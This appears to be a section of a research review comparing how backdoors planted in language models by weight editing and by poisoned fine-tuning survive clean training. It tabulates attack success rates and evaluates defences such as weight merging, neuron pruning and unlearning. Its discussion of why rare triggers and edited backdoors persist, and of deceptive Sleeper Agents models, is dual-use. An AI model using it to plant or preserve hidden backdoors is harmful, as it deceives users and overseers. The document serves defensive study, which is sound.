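Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their backdoored models on clean data for three passes. They used each task's full clean training set for the film-review and news-topic backdoors, and Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, for the other two. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, before and after this training. The last column gives results for a version of poisoned fine-tuning that also keeps the model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

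| Model and backdoor | BadEdit | Poisoned full fine-tuning | The same, outputs kept close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, film reviews | 100 → 100 | 73.7 → 22.2 | 54.7 → 29.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, news topics | 99.95 → 99.91 | 30.8 → 3.5 | 84.8 → 34.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, mother tongue | 99.8 → 99.9 | 66.6 → 0 | 91.6 → 50.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, conversation | 96.4 → 82.5 | 98.1 → 14.4 | 88.5 → 19.3 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 100 → 89.3 | 95.0 → 0 | 90.1 → 43.7 |
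| GPT-J, news topics | 100 → 85.1 | 0 → 0 | 86.9 → 18.0 |
| GPT-J, mother tongue | 99.97 → 99.85 | 41.8 → 0 | 88.5 → 37.6 |
| GPT-J, conversation | 96.9 → 84.4 | 95.5 → 11.5 | 96.2 → 13.7 |

The edited backdoors lasted far better than the fine-tuned ones, but the fine-tuned backdoors in this comparison were weak. They were trained on the same 15 examples used for the edits, and several hardly worked to begin with. Li and colleagues also trained much stronger ones on the full data sets, with an attack success rate above 99%, but this comparison doesn't include them.

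The fine-tuned conversational backdoors began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 88 to 98%, so a weak start can't explain why instruction tuning weakened them. The cause seems to be that the payload wasn't tied to the trigger. In most of the fine-tuned models, the sentiment of replies to untriggered prompts had also changed, on 71 to 88% of topics, probably because the models had become negative about almost everything. Every clean example contradicts a general habit like that, so instruction tuning should remove it quickly. After the tuning, replies to untriggered prompts still differed in sentiment on 16 to 21% of topics, which is close to the remaining ASR.

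### Fine-tuned backdoors that last

Better-trained backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning too. *Backdoor Collapse* used poisoned fine-tuning to make three newer models put an extra word at the start of their answers, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. These are the ASRs before and after:

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 90.2 → 1.6 | 88.4 → 78.6 | 98.0 → 86.0 |
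| A phrase | 96.6 → 22.8 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 84.7 |
| A paragraph | 100 → 100 | 94.5 → 92.3 | 100 → 98.0 |

Most of these backdoors survived nearly intact, but in Mistral the backdoor triggered by a word almost disappeared, while the one triggered by a paragraph was unaffected. Persistence therefore varies a great deal even among backdoors that the same researchers made with the same method.

Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training can fail to remove fine-tuned backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. In the latter, the backdoors persisted even after further training taught the models to answer without writing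 out that reasoning.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

The gradient formula suggests why both kinds of backdoor can last. A training step on a clean key k adds −ηδkᵀ to a matrix, which changes the matrix's output for the trigger's key k\* by

−ηδ(k·k\*)

Training on clean examples weakens the backdoor only if k overlaps with the trigger's key and δ also reduces the output along the payload vector r. If the trigger is rare and ordinary text doesn't set off the payload, this training does little to remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly for this reason.

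How long a backdoor lasts should then depend on how much of r also reaches ordinary text. In the two-number example from earlier sections, the ordinary key (1, 0.1) receives 0.11r from an edit that uses the covariance C and 0.55r from one that doesn't. If a clean training step cancels exactly what the ordinary key receives, the trigger keeps 0.88r after the edit with C but only 0.40r after the edit without it.

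This argument applies whether editing or fine-tuning made the change. In the example above, poisoned fine-tuning with plenty of clean data ends up close to the covariance-corrected solution, so it should produce a backdoor that lasts about as well as an edited one. Fine-tuning on 15 examples would leave a broad change that clean training soon wears away. These predictions fit both tables above, but nobody has tested them by measuring keys before and after clean training. The argument also covers only one matrix, while fine-tuning changes earlier layers too, which can move the trigger's key.

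### Edited facts often decay

Edits don't always survive further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated data, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked in models with 100 edits each, before and after training on common-sense questions.

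| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

BadEdit uses the same type of update as MEMIT, and Li and colleagues tested whether its backdoors survive full fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the table, MEMIT edits survived full fine-tuning in those same two models but collapsed in Llama-2. BadEdit's persistence may therefore be partly due to the choice of models.

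Another possible explanation for the Llama-2 result is that full fine-tuning damaged the model's recall of facts in general. On a second set of facts, Cheng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model preferred the new answer to the old one. After full fine-tuning, the success rate was 47 to 49% in five of six settings, whatever the editing method or number of edits. This is close to the 50% expected by chance.

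Edits usually decayed more when more of them were made. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the edit success rate from 97% to 67%. A backdoor needs only a few dozen key–value pairs, so the results for 100 edits are more relevant here.

AlphaEdit's results count against the argument about rare triggers. The method confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so its edits should be among the safest from clean data, but they generally decayed faster than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can overwrite these directions freely because they don't affect its loss. However, a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the keys it receives, so it should leave directions missing from the training text unchanged. Updates from adaptive optimisers such as Adam aren't strictly limited to those keys, and changes in other layers could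 also make an edit fail while its own matrix stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that further training can disable an edit by changing other layers. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer, even though it left the edited matrices unchanged. Either the keys reaching those matrices had changed, or the later layers no longer turned the value they produced into the right answer. An edited backdoor relies on the surrounding layers in the same way, so further training could disable it without changing the matrices that hold it.

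### The same defences on both kinds

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested defences on three edited and two fine-tuned classification backdoors. One of the fine-tuned ones, LWP, comes from poisoning the early layers. The other, CBA, has a trigger in several parts that must all be present. Averaging their results over two tasks and three models (GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1 7B) gives these ASRs, in percent:

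| Backdoor | Kind | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | NAD | BEEAR | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Edited | 93 | 6 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| ROME | Edited | 92 | 22 | 29 | 12 | 2 |
| MEMIT | Edited | 94 | 11 | 34 | 10 | 3 |
| LWP | Fine-tuned | 69 | 9 | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| CBA | Fine-tuned | 96 | 84 | 29 | 38 | 4 |

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns. BEEAR searches for a shift in the model's internal representations that acts like a trigger, then trains the model to resist it.

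Clean fine-tuning removed most of the edited backdoors, and BadEdit did worst of the three. Its attack success rate for the film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL fell from 98.4% to 1.5%, whereas Li and colleagues measured 100% after clean fine-tuning with the same model, task and attack. The two groups must have trained or edited the model differently, so it is risky to call edited backdoors persistent based on either result.

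Of the two fine-tuned backdoors, CBA kept an attack success rate of 84% after clean fine-tuning, while LWP's fell to 9%, about as low as the rates for the edited backdoors. CBA's trigger has several parts, which makes it especially unlikely to occur in clean text and could protect the backdoor. But LWP's original design also combines triggers, so this may not explain the difference.

Lethe removed both kinds almost completely. It fine-tunes a clean model on about a tenth of the training data and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model. It also adds dictionary definitions of words in the prompt, but the merging accounts for most of the reduction in attack success rate. On film reviews in GPT-2 XL, merging alone cut that rate from 98% to 0% for BadEdit and from 100% to 4% for CBA, while the definitions alone left both at about 90%.

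Merging works on both kinds for a simple reason. Let D_b be the backdoored model's weight difference from the base model, D_c the clean model's, and t the clean model's share in the merger. A linear merger then gives

merged weights = base weights + (1 − t)D_b + tD_c

Linear merging shrinks every part of the backdoor by the same factor, whether the backdoor sits in three matrices or in all of them. After an edit to one matrix, the trigger would add only (1 − t)s(k)r to that matrix's output. Lethe normally interpolates along an arc, but Chen and colleagues found that linear merging scored equally well overall in Llama-2. Since merging doesn't depend on how a backdoor works, its success against both edited and fine-tuned backdoors isn't evidence that they share a mechanism.

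### Pruning neurons

Li, Han and colleagues tried a more selective defence on four backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Two were edited in, using BadEdit and the similar method JailbreakEdit, and two were fine-tuned, one of them based on *Sleeper Agents*. The defence first searches for token strings that make the model comply. It then finds MLP neurons whose activity differs between prompts with and without such a string, and greatly reduces their weights. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons on average.

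Pruning reduced the average ASR in five models from 65% to 2.5% when they were tested with the original triggers. The main results combine all four backdoors, but because an ASR can't be negative, no single backdoor's ASR can exceed four times the average. In Llama-3.1 8B the average was 0.18%, so no backdoor was above 0.72%. The limit is below 6% in every other model except Llama-2, where the average was 10.45% and one backdoor could still have had an ASR of about 42%. Pruning therefore removed both kinds of backdoor in at least four models.

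Fine-tuning on safety data gave far less consistent results, and its effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the model. It reduced the average attack success rate to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 54% in Llama-2 and 53% in Llama-3.1. In the Qwen model, the rate fell below 5% for every backdoor, including the one based on *Sleeper Agents*.

The pruned neurons may not belong to the backdoors. The strings found by the search had little or no connection in meaning to the real triggers, yet they worked about as well. Gradient-guided searches can also find strings that make ordinary safety-trained models comply, so some of these neurons may be part of a general weakness in refusal. All four backdoors could depend on that weakness for their payload and still detect their triggers in different ways. A test on edited and fine-tuned backdoors with unrelated payloads would be more informative.

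### Removing one backdoor by training on another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can add a known backdoor and then remove it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* trains the model to give a fixed neutral reply to two new triggers, and then trains it to answer normally. The final attack success rate was between 0 and 8.25% in tests on backdoors from several sources, including one made with BadEdit.

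After the first stage, the old trigger can set off the new payload. In one example, an edited backdoor made Llama-2 misclassify news articles. After the researchers added their own backdoors by fine-tuning, the edited backdoor's trigger produced the neutral reply instead. This is only one example, and the new detectors may respond to any odd string, since tokens that nobody used as triggers can also activate fine-tuned backdoors, as an earlier section described.

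The old trigger seems to move to a new route through the network. In a model poisoned through human feedback, disrupting single attention heads in layers 5 and 11 originally lowered the old trigger's ASR by 97% on average. After the new backdoors were added, disrupting those heads lowered it by only about 20%, while the effect of disrupting heads in layer 7 rose from 19% to 96%. The added training apparently created much of the shared route, so successful removal doesn't mean that the backdoors shared a route beforehand. The paper's analysis of how triggers cluster inside the model covers only backdoors from fine-tuning and human feedback, not edited ones.

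Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked for overlap among backdoors already in a model, using eight backdoors in six models. Each backdoor made the model do one of eight things: switch to French, switch to German, write positive text, write negative text, output one of two fixed sentences, or write in all upper or all lower case. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation.

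In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this suppression, because training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working. The two fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppressed another when removing each of them changed the model's activations to a similar degree in the same components.

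These results suggest that the backdoors partly share a mechanism, but every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The model may have learned to ignore such sequences in general, in which case the backdoors would share the trigger detector rather than the path from it to the payload. All eight backdoors came from pretraining or continued training of the same type, and none from knowledge editing, so it remains unknown whether removing a fine-tuned backdoor in this way would weaken an edited one.

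### Adding a shared feature to clean prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues did include an edited backdoor in their search for shared features. As the first section described, suppressing one feature weakened their fine-tuned sentiment backdoor much more than the edited one. They also added each of five shared features to prompts without a trigger. The table shows how often the model then gave the same wrong sentiment that the backdoor would have produced.

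| Feature added | Fine-tuned backdoor | Edited backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 89% | 10% |
| F25828 | 71% | 13% |
| F33881 | 76% | 30% |
| F40485 | 91% | 26% |
| F59906 | 65% | 11% |

Adding these features without the trigger produced the payload much more readily in the fine-tuned model than in the edited one. One explanation is that fine-tuning changed the later layers so that they respond more strongly to these features. BadEdit changes only a few matrices, so adding a feature to the edited model should have much the same effect as adding it to the original model. If so, the features affect sentiment mostly because of the poisoned fine-tuning, and the edited backdoor produces its payload largely through a different mechanism. Adding the same features to the original Qwen3-8B would test this directly.
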